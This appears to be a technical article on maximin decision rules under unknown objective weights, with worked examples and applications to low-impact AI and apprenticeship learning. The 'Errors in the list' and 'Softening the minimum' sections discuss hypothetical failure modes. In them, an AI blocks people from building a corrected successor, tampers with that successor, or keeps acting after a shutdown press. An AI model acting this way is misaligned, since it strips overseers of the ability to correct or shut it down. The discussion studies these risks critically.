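# Maximin decisions over weightings of several objectives, and why they can ignore data

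## Several objectives, unknown weights and the maximin rule

The maximin rule is a method for choosing between options when several objectives matter but their relative weights are unknown. It scores each option by its payoff under whichever weighting of the objectives is worst for that option, then picks the option with the highest score. The central theorem behind it comes from von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper on games of strategy. Statisticians later applied the same reasoning to decisions made with data, and machine-learning researchers now use it to train models that should do well on every group of examples, not just on average.

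The rule offers a guarantee and requires no prior opinion about the weights. However, a decision-maker who follows it may see the results of an experiment and still do exactly what she would have done without them. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) calls the rule ultra-pessimistic for this reason and traces the complaint back at least to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Small differences in how a problem is set up determine whether the complaint holds.

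### Objectives, weightings and decision rules

Suppose a decision-maker has $k$ objectives, each a payoff function, so that an action $a$ has payoffs $u_1(a), \dots, u_k(a)$. A weighting $w = (w_1, \dots, w_k)$ is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, where $w_i$ is how much objective $i$ counts. The set of weightings she allows is $W$, which contains every weighting if she knows nothing about the weights and shrinks if she knows something.

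Quite different things can play the part of objectives. In statistics they are usually possible states of the world. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, describes a planner whose welfare depends on a state of nature that she does not know. The payoff in state $i$ is then objective $i$, and a weighting over states is a prior. Objectives can also be reward functions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a traffic controller whose reward mixes velocity, acceleration and headway, and recomputes the worst mixture for the current policy as training goes on. Or they can be groups of examples: Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort bird photographs into four groups by type of bird and type of background, and judge a classifier by its loss on the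 group where it does worst. (A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, so minimising the largest loss is the maximin rule under another name, "minimax".)

The mathematics is the same in these cases, but only one state of the world is true, and enough evidence may reveal which. No amount of evidence will show that one of the four groups of photographs is the "true" group, because all four exist at once.

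Now add data. Before acting, the decision-maker sees an observation $x$, which has probability $P_i(x)$ if objective $i$ is the true one. Where the data have no bearing on the objectives, the $P_i$ are all the same. A decision rule $\delta$ is a plan that says what to do for each possible $x$, perhaps with some randomisation. This is essentially what von Neumann meant by a strategy, which Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes as a complete plan covering every situation that might arise in the game. The expected payoff of a plan under objective $i$ is

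$$U_i(\delta) = \sum_x P_i(x)\, u_i(\delta(x)).$$

The maximin rule chooses the plan that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{w \in W}\ \sum_i w_i\, U_i(\delta).$$

The expected-utility rule fixes a single weighting $\pi$, the prior, and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i \pi_i\, U_i(\delta).$$

The minimax-regret rule works with regret, the payoff lost by comparison with the best action had the true objective been known. It solves

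$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_i\ \Big[\max_a u_i(a) - U_i(\delta)\Big].$$

Maximising expected utility leads to Bayesian updating, even though the formula has no explicit updating step. The weighted sum splits into a separate problem for each observation $x$, which is to choose the action $a$ with the highest $\sum_i \pi_i P_i(x) u_i(a)$. By Bayes' rule, the products $\pi_i P_i(x)$ are proportional to the posterior probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser therefore does equally well by drawing up a full plan in advance or by waiting for the data, updating and then choosing.

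The maximin formula does not split this way, because one worst-case weighting applies to the whole plan rather than a separate one to each observation. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes two procedures. The first, which the formula above uses, picks the best plan before the data arrive. The second waits for $x$, updates every allowed probability distribution, and only then takes the worst case. The two can recommend different actions, so a claim that "maximin ignores the data" has to specify the procedure.

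When $W$ contains every weighting, a plan's score under its worst weighting equals its score on its worst single objective. This is because a weighted average can never fall below the smallest of the numbers being averaged, and it equals the smallest when all the weight sits there. Sagawa and colleagues explain this in terms of linear programming, where a linear function over the set of weightings reaches its optimum at a corner, and each corner puts all the weight on a single group. So the best plan under the worst mixture of objectives is also the best plan under the worst single objective. The two can differ once something restrains the weighting. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) allows a penalty on weightings that stray far from equal shares, and with that penalty the worst case can be a mixture of several objectives.

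### A game with two actions

Action A yields (4, 0), meaning four units under the first objective and none under the second. Action B yields (0, 2). There are no data.

If the decision-maker must pick one action outright, her worst payoff is 0 either way, so maximin favours neither A nor B. She can do better by randomising. If she plays A with probability $p$, her expected payoffs under the two objectives are $4p$ and $2(1-p)$. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at $p = 1/3$. Her expected payoff is then 4/3 under each objective, and therefore under every weighting.

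The same game can be analysed in terms of the weights. If the first objective has weight $w$, A is worth $4w$ and B is worth $2(1-w)$. A decision-maker who knew $w$ would choose whichever is worth more. The payoff from that choice is lowest when $w = 1/3$, where both options are worth 4/3, so (1/3, 2/3) is called the least-favourable weighting. It puts more weight on the second objective, where the best available payoff is 2 rather than 4.

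The other rules give different answers. Under equal weights, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, so maximizing expected utility means always playing A. The minimax-regret rule gives $p = 2/3$, where the possible loss of $4 - 4p$ under the first objective equals the possible loss of $2p$ under the second.

A little knowledge about the weights can also change the maximin choice. Suppose the first weight must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Playing A for certain now earns at least $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$, which beats the 4/3 from the earlier mixture, and no mixture guarantees more. Maximin therefore chooses A, as equal weights do. The maximin choice switches to A once the lowest weight allowed on the first objective exceeds 1/3. Much of the caution that people attribute to maximin therefore comes from the choice of the set $W$.

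The result also depends on the units. If we measured the second objective in units that made B's payoff 20 instead of 2, the maximin mixture would play A five times in six. The rule needs no weights, but it does need payoffs on a common scale, and choosing that scale can reintroduce some of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

### The minimax theorem

In the game above the two calculations gave the same number, 4/3. Von Neumann's theorem says that this always happens in finite games, provided the players may randomise. Think of the weighting as the move of an imaginary opponent who wants the payoff to be low. Then

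$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i U_i(\delta) \;=\; \min_{w}\ \max_{\delta}\ \sum_i w_i U_i(\delta) \;=\; v.$$

On the left, the decision-maker commits first and the opponent picks the weighting in reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, so moving second gives no advantage. Their common value $v$ is called the value of the game. Roth's draft textbook, *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*, gives a more general version. It requires both sets of choices to be closed, bounded and convex, and the payoff to be concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the opponent's, with a smoothness condition on both. An interval of allowed weights, such as 0.4 to 0.6, meets the requirements on the opponent's choices.

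The consequence that matters most for data is that any maximin plan $\delta^*$ is a best choice under any least-favourable weighting $w^*$. The plan earns at least $v$ under every weighting, including $w^*$, and by the definition of $w^*$ no plan earns more than $v$ there. Kempthorne (2016) states this result in statistical language in *Minimax Procedures*, writing that the minimax procedure is the Bayes procedure for the least-favourable prior.

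So a maximin decision-maker acts like an expected-utility maximiser with a peculiar prior, one that comes from the payoffs rather than from any evidence about which objective is true. Doubling B's payoff to (0, 4) in the small game moves the least-favourable weighting from (1/3, 2/3) to (1/2, 1/2), though nobody has learned anything. The prior can also depend on how much data the decision-maker is about to see. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) studies a choice between two treatments under minimax regret, where the least-favourable prior is the one that makes unavoidable regret largest. Every such prior puts all its probability on states where the two mean outcomes differ by exactly $d_N$, a constant tied to the sample size $N$, which would be a strange thing to believe about two medicines.

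The converse of the result fails, because a plan can be optimal under the least-favourable weighting without being maximin. Actions A and B and every mixture of them are worth 4/3 under (1/3, 2/3), but only the mixture with $p = 1/3$ guarantees 4/3 under the other weightings. Knowing the least-favourable weighting therefore narrows the search for a maximin plan but may not identify one.

The theorem depends on randomisation more than it seems to. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. Maximin over that range, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, selects a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, yet no single probability in the range makes that bet the best of the six. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the example doesn't allow bets to be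 mixed at random. One of the other bets pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and another pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails. Choosing the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2 gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is better than the safe bet. This mixture is a best choice when heads has probability 0.4.

The theorem applies unchanged when there are data, since a plan is a more complicated action. On a graph with the weighting along the bottom and expected payoff up the side, each plan is a straight line. The best achievable payoff is the upper edge of all the lines, and the least-favourable weighting is at the lowest point of that edge. Haralick, in *Maximin Decision Rule*, draws this graph for a problem with two classes and three possible measurements. The lowest point is at a weight of 4/7 on the first class, and a mixture of two plans guarantees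 an expected payoff of 71/70 at every weighting. Without the measurement, the best guarantee would be 1/2.

*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Washington, gives an example of a maximin plan in which the decision-maker sees one ball and must name the urn it came from. Urn 1 holds 10 red balls, 20 blue and 70 green, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1 brings a loss of 10, and the opposite mistake brings a loss of 6. The maximin plan is to name urn 2 if the ball is red, urn 1 if it is green, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 if it is blue. The expected loss is then 24/11, about 2.18, whichever urn the ball came from. Without seeing the ball, the maximin plan is to name urn 1 with probability 5/8, which gives an expected loss of 3.75 for either urn.

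Here maximin uses the data and gains a good deal from them. The least-favourable prior puts 6/11 on urn 1, and under that prior a blue ball leaves the two answers exactly tied, so the maximin plan can randomise when the ball is blue. The expected-utility rule with even odds differs only on blue, where it always chooses "urn 2". That lowers the average loss to 2.1 but raises the loss to 3 if the ball came from urn 1. Minimax regret gives the maximin plan again, because the right answer has zero loss for either urn, which makes regret equal to loss.

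### Solving a game by multiplicative weights

Linear programming solves small games exactly. The multiplicative-weights method is a common tool for large games and for games whose payoffs are revealed only during play. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used it to solve games approximately and to give a short proof of von Neumann's theorem. A later survey, *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012), describes algorithms in many fields that are based on the same update.

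For a maximin problem the method goes as follows.

1. Give every objective a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their total to get a weighting, and let the decision-maker play a best action against it.
3. Multiply each objective's weight by $1 - \eta c_i$, where $c_i$ is the payoff she just earned under that objective, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Objectives on which she did well lose weight.
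4. Repeat from step 2, and at the end average the actions and the weightings over all rounds.

In the game with A and B, with payoffs divided by 4 and $\eta = 0.2$, the first weighting is even, so she plays A. This reduces the first objective's weight, but A remains the better action for three more rounds. By then the first objective's share has fallen from 0.5 to 0.29, and B is better. She plays B twice, which raises the share above one third, and then returns to A. She never settles on one action, but the proportion of rounds in which she plays A settles a little below one third. As the step size shrinks, this approaches one third, the proportion that solves the game.

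Averaging works because another kind of regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This regret is how much worse the opponent's changing weightings did, in total, than the best fixed objective would have done. Roth shows that with $k$ objectives and a suitable step size, it is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln k}$ after $T$ rounds. The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and it bounds the distance between the averaged action's guarantee and the true value $v$. By that bound, two objectives need about 28,000 rounds to come within one per cent of the payoff range. A thousand objectives need only ten times as many, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of objectives.

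### Three meanings of "ignoring the data"

Complaints that maximin neglects evidence run together several things that can happen separately.

The simplest plan is a no-data rule, which does the same thing whatever the data are, so $\delta(x) = \delta(x')$ for every pair of possible observations. It may still randomise, as long as the odds do not depend on $x$. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) calls such rules "data-invariant" and reports that maximin choice between treatments, judged by average performance, typically produces one. There are exceptions, as in the urn example, but roughly, it happens when the data would be worthless under the weighting that is worst for someone without them.

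A second possibility is that data enter only as a baseline, a reference payoff that the decision-maker subtracts before taking the worst case. She maximises the smallest of the differences $U_i(\delta) - b_i$, where $b_i$ is, say, what an expert earned under objective $i$. Suppose records show an expert averaging 3 on the first objective of the small game and 0 on the second. The differences are $4p - 3$ and $2(1-p)$, which meet at $p = 5/6$, and she beats the expert by 1/3 under every weighting. The records raise her probability of choosing A from 1/3 to 5/6, but she draws no conclusion from them about which objective the expert cared for. An expected-utility maximiser might well ask why the expert kept choosing in a way that earned nothing on the second objective.

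Subtracting a baseline does not affect the expected-utility rule with a fixed prior, because it lowers every plan's score by the same amount. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, similarly notes that adding a constant to a single reward function does not change the optimal policies. When a rule considers the worst case over several objectives, subtracting a different constant from each objective can change the chosen plan. For example, minimax regret is the maximin rule with each baseline $b_i$ set to the best payoff available under objective $i$, which is why it assigned A probability 2/3 while plain maximin assigned it 1/3.

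The last meaning applies to training models, where the objectives are losses on groups of examples and a group can end up with zero weight. If a model's loss is 0.9 on one group and 0.2 on another, the worst case is 0.9, and a slight change in the second loss does not alter it. The second group's examples therefore have no influence on the next training step, however many there are. Multiplicative weights reach the same result gradually. With a step size of 0.1, and payoffs measured as one minus the loss, the second group's share of the weight falls from a half to about 2.5 per cent in fifty rounds if the losses stay where they are. Kempthorne's notes contain the general result that a prior least favourable to a given procedure puts weight only on the states where that procedure does worst. A group regains weight once its loss catches up with the largest. Until then, its training examples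 do not shape the model, although the model may still respond well to every input, including inputs from that group.

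## Two possible utility functions and one noisy signal

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the maximin rule for an AI whose builders do not know the right utility function (the payoff function that ranks outcomes for the AI) but can list candidates that include it. Each candidate is an objective, and only one is right, so evidence can matter, as it did with the urns. In Taylor's example, maximin follows a signal that is right 75% of the time, but with different payoffs it ignores one that is right 99.9% of the time.

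### Zero at the status quo

Taylor's aim was an AI that does little harm, even at the cost of achieving less. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe the general idea as an AI that will not change the world extensively, even if its builders gave it a badly chosen goal. Taylor's version picks the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{v \in V}\ E[v(X) \mid O; \pi],$$

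where $\pi$ is a policy (a complete plan), $X$ is the outcome, $V$ is the set of candidate utility functions and $O$ is what the builders have already told the AI about the world.

A utility function has no natural zero, but the choice of zero can change the maximin decision. Taylor therefore requires every candidate to give an expected utility of 0 to the status quo, meaning whatever would happen if the AI shut down immediately. This makes the status quo a baseline in the sense of the previous section. Shutting down then guarantees an expected utility of 0, so the AI will take another action only if no candidate gives that action a negative expected utility.

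*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper on robots that treat their stated reward only as evidence of the intended one, shows that a worst-case planner's decision can depend on where zero is set. If the scale is shifted so that the second of two actions is worth 0 under every candidate reward, the planner picks the second unless the first scores higher under every candidate. Setting the first action to 0 instead would favor the first in the same way. The paper compares several reference points, including the robot's starting state and the average of what it encountered in training, and the training average worked best in its tests. Taylor's use of the status quo as zero is reasonable for an AI that should do little harm, but a different zero could lead to a different decision.

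It can also produce an AI that does nothing. If $V$ contains both $v$ and $-v$, any action that raises one lowers the other, so the AI can only shut down or act in ways that leave the expected value of $v$ unchanged. A long list of candidates has nearly the same effect. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) calls this "decision paralysis", because with enough objectives every action scores below zero on at least one of them, and the agent chooses "no action". If each action had an independent one-in-two chance of harming each of twenty objectives, only about one action in a million would harm none. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask a human for help when a simple sum of the objectives favours acting but the more cautious rule forbids it.

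The observations $O$ are included to rule out policies that raise every candidate on average but lower one of them in each universe. Suppose the AI cannot tell which of two equally likely universes it is in. In one universe, a policy raises the first candidate by 10 and lowers the second by 5, and in the other it does the reverse. Each candidate rises by 2.5 on average, so the policy passes the test. Once the AI learns from $O$ which universe it is in, the worst case is −5 and the policy fails.

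### Following the signal

To let the AI learn, Taylor changes the formula slightly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{v \in V}\ E[v(X) \mid O; \pi, v].$$

The function $v$ now both scores the outcome and affects which outcomes are likely, because what the AI will observe depends on which function is right. The formula needs no prior over the candidates, only the probability of each observation under each candidate. Taylor compares this to frequentist statistics, which also evaluates a procedure by how it performs under each hypothesis.

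Taylor's example has two candidates and three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 5 |
| $x_3$ | 3 | 3 |

Outcomes $x_1$ and $x_2$ each suit one function, and $x_3$ is a compromise. Without data, maximin selects $x_3$, which guarantees a utility of 3. A coin toss between $x_1$ and $x_2$ would guarantee only 2.5.

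Suppose the AI now sees a signal, $o_1$ or $o_2$, that points to the right function with probability 0.75. If it takes $x_1$ after $o_1$ and $x_2$ after $o_2$, it gets 5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, whichever function is right. The expected payoff is 3.75, which is more than the 3 it would get from $x_3$, so maximin selects the plan that follows the signal. With probability 0.25, this plan leads to an outcome that is worthless under the right function, even though $x_3$ was available. The plan is still the maximin choice because maximin takes the worst case over utility functions but averages over the signal's errors.

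The AI doesn't need to know the signal's exact accuracy either. If it knew only that the signal is right between 65% and 85% of the time, following it would still guarantee 3.25.

With accuracy $q$, following the signal guarantees $5q$, which beats the compromise only when $q$ is above 0.6. Between 50% and 60%, maximin takes $x_3$ whatever the signal shows, and no randomised plan does better. This is a no-data rule, although the signal does carry information. (A signal that was right less than 40% of the time would be useful again, read backwards.)

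Would an expected-utility agent do any better with such a weak signal? Take an accuracy of 55% and a prior of 0.6 on the first function. After $o_1$, the probability of the first function rises to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.55}{0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.45} \approx 0.647,$$

so $x_1$ is worth about 3.24 and beats the compromise. After $o_2$, the probability falls to about 0.551. Then $x_1$ is worth 2.76, $x_2$ is worth 2.24, and the agent takes $x_3$. By switching between $x_1$ and $x_3$ it expects 3.12, a little more than the 3 it could have had without looking. Maximin rejects the same plan because it earns 4.1 if the first function is right but only 1.65 if the second is.

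That prior makes the expected-utility rule look more responsive to evidence than it is at most other priors. At exactly 0.6, the agent starts out indifferent between $x_1$ and $x_3$, so any evidence will decide its choice. With a prior of one half, it would take $x_3$ after either observation, just as maximin does. At 55% accuracy, the signal changes the agent's choice only if its prior on the first function is between about 0.55 and 0.65 or between about 0.35 and 0.45. So ignoring the signal isn't peculiar to maximin in this example. Maximin acts like an agent with even odds, the least-favourable weighting here, and a weak signal doesn't move those odds far enough to change the choice.

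Minimax regret gives the same answers. The best available payoff is 5 under either function, so the largest regret is $5 - 5q$ for following the signal and 2 for the compromise. These are equal when $q$ is 60%, the same threshold as before.

### A better signal that maximin ignores

The symmetry of Taylor's table makes maximin look good. Here is a less symmetrical one.

| Outcome | First utility function | Second utility function |
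|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 3 | 0.5 |

Without data, a maximin AI takes $x_2$, which guarantees a utility of 1. Suppose the AI then gets a signal that is right 90% of the time. The natural plan is to take $x_1$ after $o_1$ and $x_2$ after $o_2$. If the first function is right, this plan has an expected utility of $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 4.7$. If the second is right, its expected utility is 0.9, because the signal is wrong 10% of the time and the AI then takes $x_1$.

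| Plan at 90% accuracy | Expected payoffs | Regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | (4.7, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Always take $x_2$ | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |

Maximin compares 0.9 with 1 and always takes $x_2$. It gives up 2.7 under the first function to save 0.1 under the second.

A more accurate signal does not change the decision. At 99.9% accuracy, following the signal earns an expected 4.997 if the first function is right and 0.999 if the second is, so maximin still selects $x_2$. The second function's highest payoff is 1, which it gets only from $x_2$. To use the signal, the AI must sometimes take another outcome after one of the observations, and that observation will sometimes occur when the second function is right. Any such plan therefore guarantees less than 1. The first function already gets 2 from $x_2$, so raising its payoff does not improve the worst case, and maximin selects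 the outcome that is best for the second function.

The least favourable weighting puts all the weight on the second function. An agent that starts out certain of the second function stays certain after any noisy signal, so no accuracy below 100% is enough. By contrast, at 90% accuracy, an expected-utility agent takes $x_1$ after $o_1$ and $x_2$ after $o_2$ for any prior on the first function between 1/28 and 3/4. With even odds, it expects a utility of 2.8 from following the signal, compared with 1.5 from always taking $x_2$. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) constructs a similar example in which average-case and worst-case choices differ for policies trained on several objectives.

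Minimax regret also uses the signal, since following it gives a largest regret of 0.3, which is far better than 3. The exact minimax-regret plan differs slightly from following the signal. After $o_2$, the AI takes $x_1$ one time in six, which makes both regrets 0.25.

With a perfect signal, the AI sees $o_1$ only when the first function is right, so taking $x_1$ then doesn't lower the payoff under the second function. Following the signal gives (5, 1), and always taking $x_2$ gives (2, 1). The worst cases tie at 1, so maximin doesn't favor either plan. But following the signal weakly dominates, because it is better under the first function and equal under the second. An AI that breaks ties by dominance will therefore follow a perfect signal, even though it ignores a nearly perfect one.

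This result depends on the units as well as the zero, and Taylor's normalisation fixes only the zero. If the builders measured the second function in units one fifth the size, $x_2$ would give (2, 5), and following a 90% signal would give (4.7, 4.5). Following the signal would then guarantee 4.5, compared with 2 from always taking $x_2$, so a maximin AI would follow it. The choice of units therefore determines whether the AI uses its evidence, even though it changes neither the signal nor either function's preferences.

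### What the AI already knows

Taylor points out that even in the symmetrical example, the guarantee that no candidate will lose in expectation holds only given $O$. If people know something that $O$ leaves out, a policy that looks harmless to the AI can look harmful to them. The builders should therefore put everything they know into $O$, but they can't write down everything they remember. Taylor also worries that an AI that reasons imperfectly could go wrong in the same way as one with missing information. The zero is hard to compute too, since the value of the status quo depends on such things as the chance that people will later build a friendly AI.

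But putting a lot into $O$ interferes with learning. Suppose $O$ already includes whatever connects the signal to the right utility function. Then, given $O$, the AI will see $o_1$ with the same probability $p$ whichever function is right. Following the signal yields $5p$ under the first function and $5(1-p)$ under the second. The smaller of these is at most 2.5, so the AI goes back to the compromise. Taylor says that $O$ "screens off" the utility function from later observations.

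Maximin also ignores the evidence in $O$. Suppose the AI has already seen $o_1$ and the builders count it as part of $O$. Given $o_1$, outcome $x_1$ has utility 5 under the first function and 0 under the second, so its worst case is 0 and maximin chooses $x_3$. Whether the signal was right 75% or 99% of the time doesn't matter, because the formula conditions on $O$ but has no prior for $O$ to update. The same signal affects the AI's choice when the AI plans before seeing it but not when it plans afterwards, so the two procedures from the previous section give different results here.

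A richer $O$ strengthens the guarantee but leaves less room to learn. Taylor did not see a way to avoid this trade-off while keeping the full guarantee. *Inverse Reward Design* instead proposes updating a prior over reward functions, then planning for the worst reward in a sample from the posterior. Old evidence then helps to decide which candidates the AI guards against, but the builders need a prior, which Taylor was trying to do without.

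### Errors in the list

A reader of the proposal, jimrandomh, raised two objections in *All of jimrandomh's Comments + Replies*. In the first, one candidate utility function is a mistake, and the AI foresees that people will notice and build a new AI without it. That outcome would rate poorly under the mistaken function, so the original AI has a reason to stop them, or to tamper with the new AI until it includes the mistake.

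Taylor replied that the status quo already includes people building later AIs. The zero for each candidate utility function accounts for their work, so the maximin AI will not leave the later AI's values worse off than they would normally be, unless the later AI's utility function is missing from the list. This is a good answer, but it protects results rather than the later AI itself, so the maximin AI could still block its successor if it expected to serve the successor's values equally well. The exception is also large, since people who find a mistake in the list may well find an omission at the same time.

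*Creating a satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) proposed that one AI design a second AI to pursue a goal $u$, subject to a veto by an AI that mostly cares about some other function $v$. The designer does not know $v$, so its safest option is a design that barely affects anything. In the comments, Taylor argued that if no candidate $v$ comes close to human values, such a system could destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any candidate. The maximin rule has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers only the functions on the list.

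The other objection from jimrandomh was that a function whose scores are far below the rest would take all of the AI's attention and resources. Taylor answered that setting every function to zero at the status quo mostly prevents this, but conceded that one function might be much harder to raise above zero than the others and would then take more of the effort. The second payoff table is an example. The reply to the first objection may make this problem more common. If people would probably have built a good AI anyway, the status quo is already excellent by the right utility function, so that function is very hard to raise.

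### Softening the minimum

Taylor also considers adding a small term for a main goal $u$, so that the AI maximises $\epsilon E[u]$ plus the worst case over the candidates, where $E[u]$ is calculated as if $u$ were right. This can restore learning. In the second table, let $u$ be the first function. Always taking $x_2$ scores $2\epsilon + 1$ and following the 90% signal scores $4.7\epsilon + 0.9$, so the AI follows the signal once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1/27. An expected-utility agent would follow the signal once its prior odds on the first function exceeded the same value, so $\epsilon$ is in effect a small prior.

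Taylor added the term to make the AI corrigible, meaning that it should accept correction and shutdown. If users are less likely to press a shutdown button when $u$ is right, a press is evidence against $u$, and the AI should pursue $u$ less vigorously afterwards. But the AI may not stop, because it might have lowered the values of some candidate utility functions while pursuing $u$. On learning that $u$ was wrong, it could try to raise the lowest of them, which Taylor thought could be quite dangerous.

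A softer minimum changes the rule more thoroughly. jimrandomh suggested a rule that starts out close to a plain sum and approaches maximin as the AI's resources grow. Armstrong had considered something like a soft minimum for the satisficer, and the idea came up again in the discussion of Taylor's proposal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a soft maximum as an average of the payoffs in which payoff $J_i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{\alpha J_i}$, where $\alpha$ sets the sharpness, and defines a soft minimum in a similar way. Reversing the sign of the exponent gives a soft minimum, but its score can fall when one payoff rises and the other stays the same. At $\alpha = 1$, payoffs of (2, 0.9) score about 1.17 and payoffs of (4.7, 0.9) score about 0.98, so the agent would turn down the improvement.

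One of the functions that Smith and colleagues tested avoids this. It replaces each expected payoff $x$ with $1 - e^{-cx}$ and adds up the results. More is always better, but the gains shrink as $x$ grows, so the lowest objective counts most. With $c = 1$ in the second table, following the 90% signal scores 1.58 and always taking $x_2$ scores 1.50. With $c = 2$ the order reverses, and the best plan is a mixture that follows the signal only some of the time. Once $c$ passes about 3.3, the AI stops using the signal altogether. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by ten, so the function is close to a plain sum when little is at stake and close to maximin when a lot is at stake, which is roughly what jimrandomh asked for.

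A soft minimum still needs the objectives to be on a common scale. Smith and colleagues trained agents on four small grid-world tasks, each with one reward for performance and another for avoiding side effects, and multiplied one reward or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100. In a task with breakable bottles, multiplying the performance reward by 100 lowered the exponential function's average score during training from 4.6 to −16.3. The score of a second function, logarithmic for gains and exponential for losses, fell only from 5.6 to 5.4. When they multiplied the side-effect reward by 100 instead, the second function's score fell to −4.3 and the first's only to 4.0. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the scale mainly affected how many mistakes they made while learning.

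## Learning from an expert when the reward weights are unknown

Taylor's AI learned from a signal whose accuracy it knew. Builders who know what matters in a task, but not how much each thing matters, may instead have recordings of an expert doing the task. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) applies the maximin rule to this problem. Their method uses the recordings to set a score to beat, and in some cases the recordings make no difference to what it learns.

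Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, shows why builders might prefer demonstrations to writing a reward by hand. The task is to drive a simulated car on a busy highway as fast as possible without hitting anything. Syed first set a reward of 10 for each time step at high speed, 5 at medium speed and −100 for a collision. The car drove fast and hit nothing, but it stayed off the road the whole time. With a penalty of 50 for leaving the road, it stayed on the road but had a collision every two seconds. Only the fourth set of numbers kept the car on the road, at medium speed, without crashing. This kind of trial and error could be disastrous in a real car.

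### Rewards made of features

The setting comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). An agent's actions affect which state it moves to next. The reward in state $s$ is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the weights $w$ are unknown and $\phi(s)$ lists $k$ known features of the state, such as a car's speed and whether it is touching another car. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a present one, with $\gamma$ below 1.

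The feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The value of the policy is then $V(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so the $k$ numbers in $\mu(\pi)$ determine its value under any weights. Each feature is an objective in the sense used so far.

Abbeel and Ng's solution is to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, $\mu_E$. If the distance between the two vectors is at most $\epsilon$, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one, then

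$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The learner therefore does about as well as the expert whatever the weights are. To find such a policy, the simpler of their two algorithms starts at the feature expectations of any policy and repeatedly sets the weights to $\mu_E$ minus its current point. It finds the best policy for those weights, then moves the current point along the straight line towards that policy's feature expectations, stopping where it is closest to $\mu_E$. At the end it mixes the policies it has found.

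Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward. The guarantee requires only that the learned policy's feature averages match the expert's. They tested the method on five styles of highway driving, each demonstrated for two minutes, and it reproduced all five. In one style, the driver hit as many cars as possible, and the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy.

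Syed and Schapire saw this faithfulness as a drawback. The inequality above bounds the difference in both directions, so the learner does neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

### A game against the weights

Syed and Schapire assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. More of any feature is then never worse, other things being equal, so a feature such as the number of crashes has to enter with a minus sign. The apprentice, which is their name for the learner, looks for the policy that solves

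$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big].$$

Here $\psi$ is a mixed policy, which picks one ordinary policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. The worst weighting puts all the weight on a single feature, so $v^*$ is the apprentice's gain over the expert on the feature where that gain is smallest.

The game value $v^*$ is never negative, because by von Neumann's theorem it is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and the best policy for any fixed weights is at least as good as the expert's. The value is positive exactly when some policy beats the expert on every feature.

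Suppose a policy's score on each of two features is its average per time step. Each score is at most 1, and the two cannot sum to more than 1.4. An expert scores (0.7, 0.3). The apprentice does best by improving on the expert equally on both features until the sum reaches 1.4, which gives (0.9, 0.5) and a game value of 0.2. With no expert, the apprentice maximises its lower score and gets (0.7, 0.7).

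The demonstrations changed the policy. The best policies for single features are (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), and the apprentice mixes them. Without an expert it uses each half the time, and with the expert it uses the first policy five times in six. But the least-favourable weighting is (1/2, 1/2) in both cases, even though the expert did much better on the first feature than on the second.

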